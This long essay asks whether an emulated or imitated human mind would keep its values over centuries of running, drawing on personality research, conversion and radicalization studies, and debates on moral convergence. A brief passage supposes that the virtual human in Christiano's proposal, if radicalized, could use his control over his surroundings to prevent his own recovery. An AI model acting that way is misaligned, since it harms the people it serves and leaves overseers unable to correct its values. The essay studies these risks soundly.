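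An emulation would need simulated hormones, because hormones act on brain cells and a simulation without any would be unlikely to behave like the person scanned. The Winding Number's *A review of "Age of Em" by Robin Hanson* (2020) therefore seems too quick to object to some of Hanson's predictions on the ground that an emulation has no hormones. Somebody would have to choose the hormone levels, and puberty, pregnancy and menopause would happen only if the software included them. Holding the levels steady would remove one cause of change over a lifetime, but it would also produce a condition no human has experienced, such as three hundred years with the hormones of a 30-year-old.

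Emulations would still have social roles, though perhaps in an unfamiliar form. W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Principles of Personality Continuity and Change* gives becoming a spouse, parent or boss as examples of roles that can change personality. Over 500 years, an emulation could go through ten careers and outlast dozens of friendships, or spend the whole time as a researcher who never has a child. If maturation comes from taking on responsibilities for the first time, most of it should happen within the first few decades, and personality change would then level off long before it went beyond the human range.

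Roles can also keep people as they are. Sociable people seek out sociable company, suspicious people read threats into neutral remarks, and warm people bring out warmth in others. When Fraley and Roberts removed this two-way influence between people and their surroundings from the simulations, the correlations fell much faster. The virtual human in Christiano's 2012 proposal builds his own world and picks his own colleagues. He would have far more control over his surroundings than any living person, so they might reinforce his character for a very long time. But in the same model, with no constant part, the correlation still eventually falls to zero.

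The sense of limited time is a more awkward case because it depends on what the imitation believes. According to Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory, people who expect a long future give priority to learning and new contacts, while those who expect little time turn to close relationships and what is emotionally meaningful now. Age matters mainly because older people usually have less time left. When Carstensen and her colleagues asked older people to imagine a medical advance that would give them another twenty years, their preference for familiar company largely disappeared. An imagined scenario is weak evidence about a real change of outlook, but on this theory an emulation scanned at 75 and promised a thousand years might regain some of a young adult's priorities. Another copy, told that it would stop within days, might focus even more on close relationships. If so, telling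 an emulation how long it will run would affect its values from the start.

### Hanson's case that old minds become fragile

Hanson expects emulated minds to age even without bodies. In his scenario, a typical emulation runs about 1,000 times faster than a human. He told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that emulations would need to retire after roughly a subjective century because their minds would have become too fragile to compete with younger workers. He told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that retired emulations would run more slowly. This costs less, since an emulation at half speed needs about half the computing power, although AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* notes that the cost of storing its memories stays about the same.

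Hanson's reason is a hypothesis from *Why Does Software Rot?* that complex systems which adapt to one context tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He says this happens in brains, software, species and individual cells. He distinguishes a system's content, which is easy to change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which is not. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture becomes to change. For example, someone who has spent eighty years learning law has built thousands of habits on a few early ideas about what a rule is, and would have to rebuild most of those habits to think like a physicist.

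The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disputes the software half of the analogy. He argues that heavy updating has made some old software more flexible, citing Linux, an operating system that began on ordinary PCs and now runs much of the internet. Hanson replies that such systems last because their core architecture still suits the problem, and that programmers have to start again when it no longer does. According to a course reading from MIT OpenCourseWare, most software is brittle because of the way people design it, whereas living things adapt well. Since an emulation copies a living brain, both sides' software examples are weak evidence about it.

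Human ageing is better evidence, though it mixes two causes. People's scores on tests of speed and of reasoning about unfamiliar problems fall with age, while their vocabulary and general knowledge last much longer. That looks like the loss of flexibility Hanson describes, but an 80-year-old brain has eighty years of both experience and physical wear, and only the experience would carry over to an emulation kept free of decay. One reader of Hanson's post argued that older scientists' declining faculties, and their incentive to defend the old theories in which they have all their expertise, already explain why they resist new ones. An emulation without physical decline would still have that incentive.

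High correlations between people's scores when young and when old do not show how much their abilities have changed. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies that followed abilities such as reasoning and processing speed over time, and Replication Index reports a correlation of .67 between intelligence at 11 and at 70. That correlation would be the same if everyone had lost half their mental speed.

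Personality is a more direct test. If accumulated experience made people steadily more rigid, their rank-order stability should keep rising with age. Roberts and DelVecchio found that it levelled off after 50, and Bleidorn and colleagues, in a larger meta-analysis, found little increase after 25. So personality, at least, does not seem to become steadily more rigid through adult life. Hanson's claim is mainly about learning new skills, where it may still be right. But his subjective century is a guess about when a worker stops being competitive, and no experiment has isolated the effect he relies on.

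If he is right, value drift might slow as the mind became less flexible, but this would happen late. If an emulation's values regressed towards the average at the usual rate for a century and then stopped changing, their correlation with its original values would be only .13. The emulation would also be badly suited to ten thousand years of moral philosophy, since its conclusions might stay the same only because it could no longer take in new arguments.

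#### Would memory run out?

A few centuries of memories would probably not fill the brain's storage. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that people retain about two bits of information a second, and roughly a billion bits over a lifetime. At that lifetime rate, 500 years would add about seven billion bits to a brain with roughly a hundred trillion connections. Landauer's figure may leave out much of what people know, such as how to ride a bicycle, but the brain would have room even if his estimate were a thousand times too low.

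Forgetting is the more likely problem. Brains store many memories in overlapping sets of connections, so new learning can disturb older memories. An emulation with plenty of capacity left might still remember little of its life before the scan. Hanson notes that people already extend their memories with writing and recordings. An emulation could keep far better records, including a recording of every conversation it had. It could then look up what it used to care about, but reading that it once gave a fifth of its income to strangers would not necessarily make it want to do so again.

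### What the very old can show

The longest documented human life is that of Jeanne Calment, who died in France in 1997 at 122. Some people reach 100 with clear minds, which shows that a century of experience does not by itself destroy a personality and is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Hanson. But these people are a tiny and unusually healthy minority, and studies of them often leave out those whose minds failed earlier. They also have aged bodies and little time left, neither of which need be true of an emulation.

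Researchers also could not easily decide between the models. Over a hundred years, a random walk predicts a correlation of .45 and a fixed core predicts .51. Even with error-free questionnaires, researchers would need to test more than a thousand people in early childhood and again past 100 to have a good chance of telling those figures apart. They could instead look at the spread of scores, which would more than double under a random walk, but a finding that it stays the same would apply only to people with human bodies living among other people. There are no observations of an emulation's second century.

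## How often do a person's values change suddenly?

The models in the previous section add up small yearly changes, so they leave out the person who turns against most of what he lived for within a few weeks. Such upheavals are rare in a human lifetime, but even a rare event becomes likely if a mind runs for long enough. If it has the same chance *p* of happening every year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is

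1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>t</sup>.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.2% a year for an event that reverses a person's values. About one person in nine would go through such an event in sixty years of adult life. For an imitation, the chance would be 18% in one century, 63% in five and 86% in ten.

Rare upheavals matter most if slow change levels off, as it does in the fixed-core model. In that model, slow change alone never brings the correlation with a person's starting values below .50. But if each upheaval replaced the core with that of someone picked at random, the correlation would be about .18 after 500 years and .07 after a thousand. If values instead regress to the average at 2% a year, the person has lost most of what made their values distinctive by the time the first upheaval is likely to come.

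At 0.2% a year, a four-year survey of 1,000 people would include about eight upheavals, too few to move its averages noticeably.

### A rate from religious switching

Leaving one's childhood religion is the best-documented change of roughly this kind. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) used two Pew Research Center surveys and found that 35% of American adults had moved away from the religion, or lack of one, in which they grew up. Of these people, 85% said they had switched by age 30, and 46% said they had switched as children or teenagers.

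That leaves about 5% of adults who switched after 30. American adults have lived, on average, about twenty years past 30, so the rate after that age is roughly 0.25% a year, close to the illustrative figure. Between 18 and 30 it is about 1.2% a year. At the 0.25% rate, an imitation would have a 22% chance of switching within one century and a 71% chance within five. A copy of a 20-year-old that kept the 1.2% rate would have a 70% chance within the first century. Nobody knows whether the rate falls after 30 because the brain has matured or because people have settled into marriages, jobs and congregations, and an emulation might have none of those.

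The rate also depends on where and when people live. In another Pew study, of 36 countries, half of South Korean adults had left their childhood faith, compared with just under 30% of Americans (Washington Times, 2025). Among Americans raised in a religion, 74% of those aged 65 and over still belong to it, but only 55% of those under 30 do, even though the older group has had far longer to leave. So a constant yearly chance of change is a poor description even of living people.

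These figures miss anyone who left a religion and came back, and they count two switches by the same person as one. A bigger problem is that many of the switches were neither sudden nor changes of values. Of people who had left their childhood religion, 38% said that gradually drifting away was a very important reason, and 38% said the same about religion not mattering in their lives. A man who stops calling himself a Methodist after twenty years away from church has hardly changed what he cares about. If only one late switch in ten were a sudden change of values, the rate would be 0.025% a year, and the chance of such a change over five centuries would be about 12%.

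### What changes when someone converts

In *Religious Conversion and Personality Change*, Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) concluded from earlier research that conversion has very little effect on temperament or the Big Five personality traits, but can transform a person's goals, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life means. On this account, an irritable atheist might become a missionary and stay just as irritable. This matters for the estimates in the previous section because the yearly stability of .98 comes from personality questionnaires, and a questionnaire about irritability would not detect this change.

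Most of the studies behind that conclusion relied on converts' memories, and converts may remember their old selves as worse than they were. *In Search of the Psychological Antecedents and Consequences of Christian Conversion*, by Hui, Cheung and colleagues, avoided this problem by questioning people before they converted. The study followed 455 non-Christians in Hong Kong and Macau, many of them young and some recruited through churches. Three years later, 46 had become Protestants. The researchers compared them with 92 people who were Christians throughout and 92 who never were.

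The converts' personalities changed no more than anyone else's, but five of Schwartz's ten values changed differently in the three groups. Converts came to care more about benevolence and tradition, and their interest in achievement fell more than other people's. They also came to care less about conformity, which the researchers had not expected. These shifts were modest, with group membership explaining only about 4 to 6% of the differences in how much each of the five values changed. The questions about tradition were also not very reliable.

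The study also suggests that converts are hard to spot in advance. Personality, values and mood at the start did not predict who would convert. The only clear predictor was the belief that there is only one true religion. With only 46 converts, the study could have missed weaker predictors, but its results suggest that a questionnaire is unlikely to identify people whose emulations would never convert.

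A larger study found even less upheaval. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2023) used eleven rounds of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults, including 181 who converted to Christianity and 450 who left it. Most of the change was in religious belief and practice. Converts became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable, whereas converts who look back tend to report improvement on all three. People who left Christianity lost their faith gradually, both before and after leaving. The study measured personality, well-being and religion, so it did not test the claim about goals and life meaning.

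An imitation that converted might later lose its new faith, but this might not restore its old values. Researchers quoted by the British Psychological Society warn against treating the loss of faith as conversion in reverse, because its effects differ from person to person.

### People who say their values turned upside down

Some people describe a complete reversal of their values. Miller and C'de Baca (2001), in *The Landscape of Quantum Change*, use "quantum change" for a sudden, vivid and lasting transformation that a person experiences as good. It may be an insight or something more mystical, and it often takes only minutes. More than four out of five of the people they interviewed said it took them completely by surprise.

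These people ranked 50 values by how important each was to them before and after the event. Spirituality rose from the bottom third of the list to first place among men and third among women, according to Spirituality & Health's *Anatomy of a Quantum Change* (2012). After the event, men cared much less about achievement, fame and power, and women cared less about fitting in and safety. Family stayed near the top for both.

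The participants gave both rankings from memory, on average eleven years after the event. The researchers had also sought out people with such stories, so the sample was unlikely to include anyone whose transformation had worn off after a month. It had only 55 people, and nobody can calculate a yearly rate from a group chosen this way. Their accounts do show that a person can experience a reversal of values without any drug or injury and remain convinced of it for more than a decade.

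A person's conduct can take longer to change than their values. John Newton, the sea captain who wrote "Amazing Grace", had a religious experience during a storm at sea in 1748, but made several slaving voyages before he changed his life. Some habits never changed. One man who had what he called an incredible experience admitted that he still took his family for granted.

Miller, in *Featured Research*, adds that the people he interviewed were far more alike after the experience than before it. If that is right, sudden change can resemble the slower change that Damian and colleagues found over fifty years, in which people became more typical and less like their former selves. After such an event, an emulation might have admirable and fully human values that the person scanned would not have recognized as her own.

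### Radicalization

Sudden changes can also be harmful. Radicalization is the process by which someone comes to support or use violence for a cause. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko separate radical opinion from radical action and picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about the cause at its base, then sympathizers, then those who think violence is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to take part. The action pyramid has inactive people at its base, then legal activists, then illegal activists, and terrorists at the top. A person can climb one pyramid without climbing the other, and can skip levels.

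Their model includes many mechanisms that push people upwards. Someone may have a personal grievance, be angry about the treatment of a group, or love someone who is already involved. Small steps can also lead to larger ones, as when a student who agrees to carry a parcel finds it harder to refuse to carry a gun. The evidence is mostly case histories, including those of nineteenth-century Russian revolutionaries. These show that each mechanism can occur, but not how often. The separation of opinion from action has better support, since far more people tell pollsters that political violence is justified than ever commit any.

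Arie Kruglanski, another psychologist, bases his theory on the desire to matter, which he calls the quest for significance. In his account, failure or humiliation awakens this desire, a narrative presents violence as the way to earn respect, and a network of believers makes the narrative credible. In 2017, Kruglanski, Katarzyna Jasko and Gary LaFree tested this on about 1,500 people who had committed ideologically motivated crimes in the United States. Those who had failed at work, suffered rejection or had radical friends were more likely to have been violent. But everyone in the study was already an extremist, so it cannot explain why these people became extremists when most humiliated people do not.

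If Kruglanski is right, radicalization may begin without any change in what a person ultimately wants. He still wants to matter, but he has come to believe that violence is the way to do it. His values change later, if the cause crowds out his concern for his family and for the people he might kill. The earlier change in belief would give an imitation's overseers some warning, provided they could see its beliefs as well as its behaviour.

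No one has a reliable figure for how often people leave extremist groups, because the groups keep no public records and researchers mostly meet members who have left or been caught. Many do leave. Thomas Renard found that fewer than 5% of people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium returned to it. However, fear of prison could make people give up violence (which researchers call disengagement) without giving up the outlook behind it (deradicalization). Even sincere deradicalization can be incomplete. Pete Simi and colleagues interviewed 89 former American white supremacists, some of whom had rejected the ideology but still had hateful reactions they did not want.

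Leaving matters to the arithmetic too, because the cumulative formula gives the chance that a mind has *ever* been radical. If a mind becomes radical with probability *p* each year and recovers with probability *q*, the share of its time that it spends radical settles at

*p* / (*p* + *q*).

If *p* is 0.2% and *q* is 10%, both invented figures, that is about 2%. That might be safe enough for a worker whose output other people check each week. But the final verdict of Christiano's virtual human controls everything, so he could do immense harm if he were radical on the day he gave it, and even more if he used his power over his surroundings to prevent his own recovery.

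### Drugs and brain damage

A change in the brain can alter values without any argument or grievance. Psychedelic drugs are reputed to do this, and people who take them often agree. In *Learning from boundlessness*, 23% of participants described a shift in purpose and values after a psychedelic experience. These self-reports of a striking event have the same weakness as converts' memories. *Psychedelic unselfing*, a theoretical paper, proposes that the drug makes people less self-centred, which lets them notice what is good apart from their own interests. On this account, they may then become lastingly motivated by these goods. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next, so a profound experience may leave a person's values unchanged.

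Studies that measure people before and after they take a psychedelic have given mixed results. In 2011, Katherine MacLean and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, to 52 people. Those who had a full mystical experience were more open afterward, even more than a year later. But when other researchers compared psilocybin therapy with an ordinary antidepressant in people with depression, personality changed to a similar degree in both groups, so recovery from depression may explain much of the change. Sandeep Nayak and colleagues surveyed people before and after they used psychedelics. Afterward, people saw more signs of mind in animals, plants and objects, but whether they were believers or atheists did not change. In *Examining changes in personality following shamanic ceremonial use of ayahuasca*, Weiss calls the earlier evidence on personality mixed and notes that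 the studies were small and did not check with anyone who knew the participants. On this evidence, one dose seldom reverses a person's values.

The most famous case of sudden change followed a brain injury. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of Phineas Gage's brain, and his doctor wrote that friends found him "no longer Gage". He later drove stagecoaches in Chile for years, which suggests that he recovered more than the popular story implies. Studies of groups of patients also conflict. In one from 1986, relatives of 74% of people with severe head injuries said five years later that the patient's personality had changed. But when John Kurtz and colleagues asked relatives of a small group of patients to describe them before and after the injury on a standard Big Five questionnaire, most traits had barely changed. The relatives in the 1986 study may have been thinking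 of a short temper and constant tiredness, which such a questionnaire covers poorly.

The clearest evidence that damage can change values comes from frontotemporal dementia, a disease that destroys the front and sides of the brain, often in middle age. Many patients lose interest in other people's feelings. The neurologist Bruce Miller and colleagues (2001) studied 72 patients and found seven whose political, social or religious values had changed dramatically. In six of the seven, the worst damage was in the frontal lobe on the non-dominant side, usually the right. Only one of the other 65 patients had that pattern. This is a strong contrast, though it rests on only seven cases. Perhaps one person in 750 develops the disease over a lifetime, so it adds little to the overall rate of sudden change in people's values.

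### Which of these could happen to an emulation?

An emulation could convert or become radical much as a person does, through experience, argument and company. Its surroundings might make these changes more or less likely. A solitary emulation would meet no recruiters, but it would also have no old friends to talk it out of a new obsession.

Drugs would affect an emulation only if the software represented what they do to brain cells. Someone could simulate a dose of psilocybin, or alter the simulated cells in ways that no drug can. An emulation could not suffer a blow to the head and need not develop dementia, although a scan of someone in the early stages of frontotemporal dementia would preserve the damage already done. Corrupted files and faulty updates might have effects similar to those of brain damage. How often they occurred would depend on the engineers, so we cannot estimate their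 rate from studies of human patients, and we have no reason to expect the resulting changes to stay within the human range.

Learned imitators can't suffer brain injuries, but further training can change their behaviour abruptly. They can also write like someone who has converted without having gone through a conversion themselves.

### Can anyone choose such a change rationally?

An emulation might also seek out a transformation, perhaps by joining a faith or altering its simulated brain. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot rationally make some choices of this kind in the usual way, by multiplying how likely each outcome is by how much they would value it and choosing the option with the highest total.

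Paul's argument is about experiences that transform a person in two ways. They teach her something she could learn only by having them, as people learn the taste of durian only by eating it, and they change what she cares about most. Having a first child may do both. Before the birth, a woman cannot say how much she would value being a mother, because she does not know what it would be like for her. She also has to decide whether to judge the choice by her current preferences or by those that motherhood would give her. Paul compares this to an offer to become a vampire, where everyone who has accepted is delighted but is judging by the preferences they gained as a vampire.

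The people Miller and C'de Baca interviewed almost always thought their transformation was good for them. They may have been right, but they would probably have said the same if the experience had simply replaced the standards by which they judged it.

Paul suggests choosing on other grounds, by asking whether one wants to discover who one would become. Some philosophers reply that this is premature, because people can learn from others how a choice usually turns out even if they cannot imagine how it feels. Paul objects that the average may not apply to the person choosing, and that relying on it means giving up control of a deeply personal decision. Learning from others also works less well for a very long run, because nobody has lived for 300 years.

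Richard Pettigrew keeps the usual method but counts the values of both the present and the future self. Suppose a man's present self rates entering a monastery at −10, and the monk he would become rates it at +20. With equal weights the total is +5, and he should enter. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, the total is −2.5, and he should not. This makes the calculation possible, but the result depends on the weights, and the present and future selves may disagree about those too.

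Agnes Callard doubts that people usually choose new values all at once. Someone who wants to love classical music goes to concerts that half bore her, guided by a dim sense of what she hopes to appreciate, and acquires the value by working towards it. Callard calls this *aspiration*, and it makes many deliberate changes look more rational than Paul allows. *Personal Growth and Well-Being in the Time of COVID* draws on Callard and Paul to distinguish aspiration from self-cultivation, in which people get better at applying the values they already have. But aspiration doesn't explain changes that come as a surprise, as most quantum changes did.

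Elizabeth Barnes defends the simpler response that people can reasonably refuse a transformation because of what they care about now, even if they would be glad of it afterwards. Most people would turn down a pill that made them enjoy cruelty, however happy its users were. Designers who want an imitation to represent the person they scanned have reason to agree with Barnes. But if they gave the later self no weight, they would also rule out any improvement in values that the present self could not yet appreciate. The hope of such improvements is a large part of the reason to let an imitation reflect for so long.

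## Should we expect long reflection to settle on one set of values?

Reflection is deliberate thinking about what to value, in light of new information and arguments. People who want an imitation to reflect for centuries usually hope for convergence, where different starting points lead to the same or similar values. If values converge, it hardly matters whom the designers scan or which book the emulation reads first. The alternative is path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order or manner in which experiences and arguments arrive.

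### What would have to converge

Suppose a judge is torn between loyalty to her family and fairness to strangers, and a thousand copies of her each think about it for five hundred subjective years. Someone who predicts convergence may mean only that each copy will eventually stop changing its mind. They may mean that all the copies will reach the same final view, whatever they read along the way. Or they may mean that copies of other people, including the judge's worst enemy, would reach that view too.

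Different proposals need different versions of the claim that long reflection settles on one set of values. In Christiano's scheme for indirect normativity, the virtual human has to stop changing his mind, or he will never reach a final verdict. If a different course of reflection would have led him to a different verdict, his verdict depends partly on chance features of his surroundings. If other people would not have reached the same verdict, everyone else has to live with one man's values.

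Some simple arithmetic makes the differences easier to see. Let *x* stand for how a person weighs strangers against family, with positive numbers favouring strangers, negative numbers favouring family and 0 an exact balance. Each round of reflection takes the old *x* and returns a new one. Suppose the rule is

*x* → 0.5*x* + 1.

Someone who starts at 10 moves to 6, then 4, then 3. Someone who starts at −6 moves to −2, then 0, then 1. Each round halves the distance to 2, so after ten rounds the gap between them has shrunk from 16 to about 0.016. The effects of a chance encounter fade just as quickly.

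Reflection would settle on one set of values if something independent of the person pulled her toward them at every step. That could be moral truth or a human nature that everyone shares, but it could equally be constant propaganda. Stuart Armstrong noted that if a process has few possible endpoints, it does more to determine the outcome than the values people start with. He imagined ten trillion starting points leading to a thousand endpoints, and thought this would both rule out a single moral truth and show that the process was flawed. A reader replied that most methods of improving anything have fewer endpoints than starting points. Both have a point, so agreement after reflection is weak evidence of truth until we know what produced it.

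Now suppose the rule is

*x* → *x* + 0.1(*x* − *x*³).

Near 0 the cubed term is negligible, so each round moves a person about 10% further in the direction she already leans. The cubed term grows as she moves away from 0, and it stops her at +1 or −1. If two people start at 0.01 and −0.01, the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.05 after ten rounds, 0.34 after thirty and 1.93 after sixty, when they are almost at +1 and −1.

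This represents reflection in which a person judges new arguments by the values she already has, and resolves inner conflicts in favour of whichever side is slightly stronger. Someone at exactly 0 stays there until something like a novel or a bad night's sleep tips her one way. A nudge of 0.01 at that moment determines which values she holds for the next five centuries. If she has already settled at +1, the effect of the same nudge shrinks by about a fifth each round and soon becomes negligible.

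Two other rules cover the remaining possibilities. A person might accept correction but keep checking the result against her original convictions. If *s* is her starting value, the rule *x* → 0.5*x* + 0.5*s* + 1 describes this, and her value settles at *s* + 2. Or each new self might want a little more of whatever the last one wanted, as in *x* → *x* + 1, which never settles.

| Rule | Does one person come to rest? | At the same point by every route? | Do different people agree? |
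|---|---|---|---|
| *x* → 0.5*x* + 1 | Yes, at 2 | Yes | Yes |
| *x* → 0.5*x* + 0.5*s* + 1 | Yes, at *s* + 2 | Yes | No |
| *x* → *x* + 0.1(*x* − *x*³) | Yes, nearly always at +1 or −1 | No | No |
| *x* → *x* + 1 | No | No | No |

Describing a person's real values takes far more than one number, and a person might follow one rule when thinking about cruelty and another when thinking about family. But philosophers who argue about convergence are in effect arguing about which of these rules reflection resembles.

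### The case for convergence

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Mathematicians in different countries come to agree because there is something for them to be right about, and a realist can expect the same of ethics, given enough time. Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), thought that people who knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences would have similar beliefs about what matters. Ethics may have progressed slowly because human brains are bad at it. Bostrom suggested that the most celebrated philosophers might be like dogs walking on their hind legs, just barely able to do it at all. (An emulation would have much more time than they had, but the same sort of brain.)

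If realism works this way, it supports every version of the claim, from each copy settling on a view to everyone agreeing. But it supports them only for beliefs, and a person can believe that something is right without caring about it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of people who come to believe they ought to donate to charity and still don't. Some philosophers think that moral beliefs always motivate, but then people who don't want to be motivated have a reason to avoid arguments that might convince them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect that the moral truth, if there is one, would strike most people as weird or even alien. An imitation might therefore learn what is right after a thousand years of reflection and still care about something else.

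In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith starts from the observation that when two people argue about whether a man has a reason to keep his promise, they seem to disagree about one thing rather than each report a private taste. Smith concluded that a claim about reasons is a claim about what all fully rational people would want done in the man's circumstances. Fully rational people, in his sense, have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they deliberate correctly, which includes working their desires into a coherent whole. So if there are any reasons of this kind, fully rational people must agree about them, in what they want as well as what they believe.

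Smith accepted that, on his account, there are no such reasons if fully rational people would not agree. An analysis of what people mean by "reason" cannot show that fully rational people would agree, so he relied on experience. Moral arguments between real people often end in agreement, and some of the remaining disagreements can be explained by ignorance or bad reasoning. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects.

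How well past agreement predicts future agreement depends on what caused it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that values in industrial societies have been moving in a liberal direction, and offer several explanations that don't involve better reasoning. The shift may have been a single wave of change that could easily have gone another way if a different country had industrialized first. Liberal values may have spread because they suit industrial economies. Or countries may conform because it makes trade easier and war less likely. The Mormon Church had long endorsed polygamy, but after intense pressure from the American government, its president received a revelation against it in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. None of these pressures would act on an emulation alone in a simulated office. People with different ultimate aims also agree on a lot today because health and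 wealth are useful for almost any aim, and that agreement could break down once everyone has plenty of both.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, proposed that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, the AI would act on these wishes only to the extent that they converge, meaning that most existing people, extrapolated in this way, would predictably want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about much else.

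Coherent extrapolated volition therefore needs just enough agreement among people to give the AI something to do. Yudkowsky hopes for agreement only among humans, who at least have similar brains and a common ancestry, while Smith hopes for it among all fully rational agents. Under the moral theory behind Yudkowsky's plan, which Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains, an AI that wanted only paperclips could hear every moral argument and keep making paperclips without making any mistake.

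Christiano's answer, in a discussion of his proposal, was to let deliberation continue until people could expect it to have converged adequately. He thought this required no theory of how the mind works, only the ability to predict what would happen as it reflected. This is a good answer to the worry that a thousand years might be too short, but more time helps only if reflection brings views together. Under the rule with two endpoints, the two people who began at 0.01 and −0.01 are never closer than they are at the start, and anyone who checked on them after ten rounds might conclude that they had converged adequately. Even if one mind has stopped changing, that does not show it would have stopped at the same place by another route.

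### The case against it

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose program has a slot for its goal, filled in with "maximize paperclips!" Engineers could make the robot far more intelligent, then check the slot to confirm that its values had not changed. Carlsmith assumes that a human brain has no such slot. Its beliefs, desires and habits of thought are mixed together, and reflection has to separate them before there is anything as definite as a goal. Reflection therefore partly creates the values it is supposed to reveal, so an emulation could not follow an instruction to correct its mistakes and leave its values alone.

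Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) criticizes the popular suggestion of giving a person all the facts and seeing what she wants. A person can learn some of those facts only by living through experiences like the transformative ones Paul describes. A woman who has spent ten years as a soldier will not experience a convent as a newcomer would, so what she learns from each life depends on which came first. Wiping her memory between the two lives would only postpone the problem, because someone with a particular temperament must eventually remember both and compare them. Engineers could actually run an emulation through both lives, but they would have to choose the order.

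Carlsmith adds that facts alone cannot settle a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake. The person also needs a method for resolving it, and methods differ. When an intuition clashes with a simple principle, some people give up the intuition and others give up the principle. Physicists have a reason to favour simple theories, which have often predicted well, but if moral realism is false, ethics has no equivalent of a successful prediction. The person could choose the method they currently prefer, but their preferences about methods may also conflict, and their decision might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast. Using the best method to choose a method would be circular, because they would first have to decide which method is best.

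These arguments challenge the idea that all paths of reflection lead to the same values, but it is still quite possible that each copy would eventually settle on some set of values. Carlsmith also worries about when to stop reflecting. If we define what is valuable for a person as whatever ten copies of that person would want after a thousand years of thought, he wonders why we shouldn't use a hundred copies and a billion years instead. But this is a problem about which verdict should count as final, and a mind could stop changing long before anyone solved it.

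Sharon Street, a constructivist, challenges Smith more directly. In her view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from the values she already has, together with logic and the facts, and being rational doesn't commit her to any particular values. One of her examples is an ideally coherent Caligula who knows everything relevant and wants above all to torture people. Nothing in his outlook would lead him to show mercy. If such a person is possible, fully rational agents need not agree on values.

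We can't infer much about how common people like Caligula are from the fact that one is possible. Street explains many human values by natural selection, which would have favoured ancestors who cared for their children and returned help, so she has reason to expect human values to overlap a good deal. But the same explanation is a problem for realists who trust reflection to find the truth, because reflection tests each value against a person's other values, which natural selection also shaped. If natural selection pushed all these values in the same wrong direction, people could agree after long reflection and all be mistaken.

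#### Are humans alike enough?

Yudkowsky's hope for humans depends on their being more like each other than like AIs, and in *An even deeper atheism* Carlsmith asks why that likeness should be enough. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI could settle on any of several "reflectively coherent fixpoints", sets of values that survive their own scrutiny, as +1 and −1 do in the rule above. He reasons that the world corrects false predictions but not goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument fails to apply to people, who also start from different places and have to reconcile conflicting impulses. He calls the belief that humans would converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

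Carlsmith's best example is the contrast between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, and they agree on most practical questions. But given complete control of the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it to be empty. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share the same track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map.

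Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that today's moral agreement gives little reason to expect agreement after long reflection, because humanity has done so little moral reflection so far. They compare this to two people who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the two must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill picture reflection as at least partly a random walk, like the one discussed earlier for slow drift.

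They also think that moral theories leave too many details open. Two people might both end up as classical utilitarians and still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have most of it and what sort of brain produces it most efficiently. If these questions have no correct answers, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with different intuitions should answer them the same way. They compare appealing to shared human preferences, as people who think there is no moral truth sometimes do, to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

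How much the arguments against convergence matter depends on how closely people need to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of what the universe could offer, which they have argued elsewhere is a very narrow target. An imitation that advises a government on torture needs far less precision. Carlsmith himself doubts that many of his possible future selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, however much they disagreed about other things. The arguments are therefore strong against exact agreement on the best possible world, but much weaker against rough agreement on what would be an atrocity.

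### Armstrong's seven selves

A person can also approve of every change she makes and end up with values she would have hated at the start. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) describes how this might happen to him. He wants to be more altruistic, so he makes himself value other people more. The second Armstrong becomes perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals. The third finds no good reason to favour humans and cares equally about all sentient creatures. The fourth finds the definition of sentience arbitrary and extends his concern to every living thing. The line between living and non-living things is also unclear, so the fifth decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Since anything might be beautiful to the right observer, the sixth values everything. The seventh is distressed to see animals eating one another and damaging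 valuable rocks, so he sets out to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong thought this was possible but did not predict it, and he did not think the seventh self's values were any better for having developed from his own. Each self accepted the next step by the standards it had at the time, so nothing kept later values close to the original ones, just as repeating *x* → *x* + 1 moves a number further from where it started. The seventh Armstrong's values might well stop changing, since a world of undisturbed rocks would give him little reason to reconsider them.

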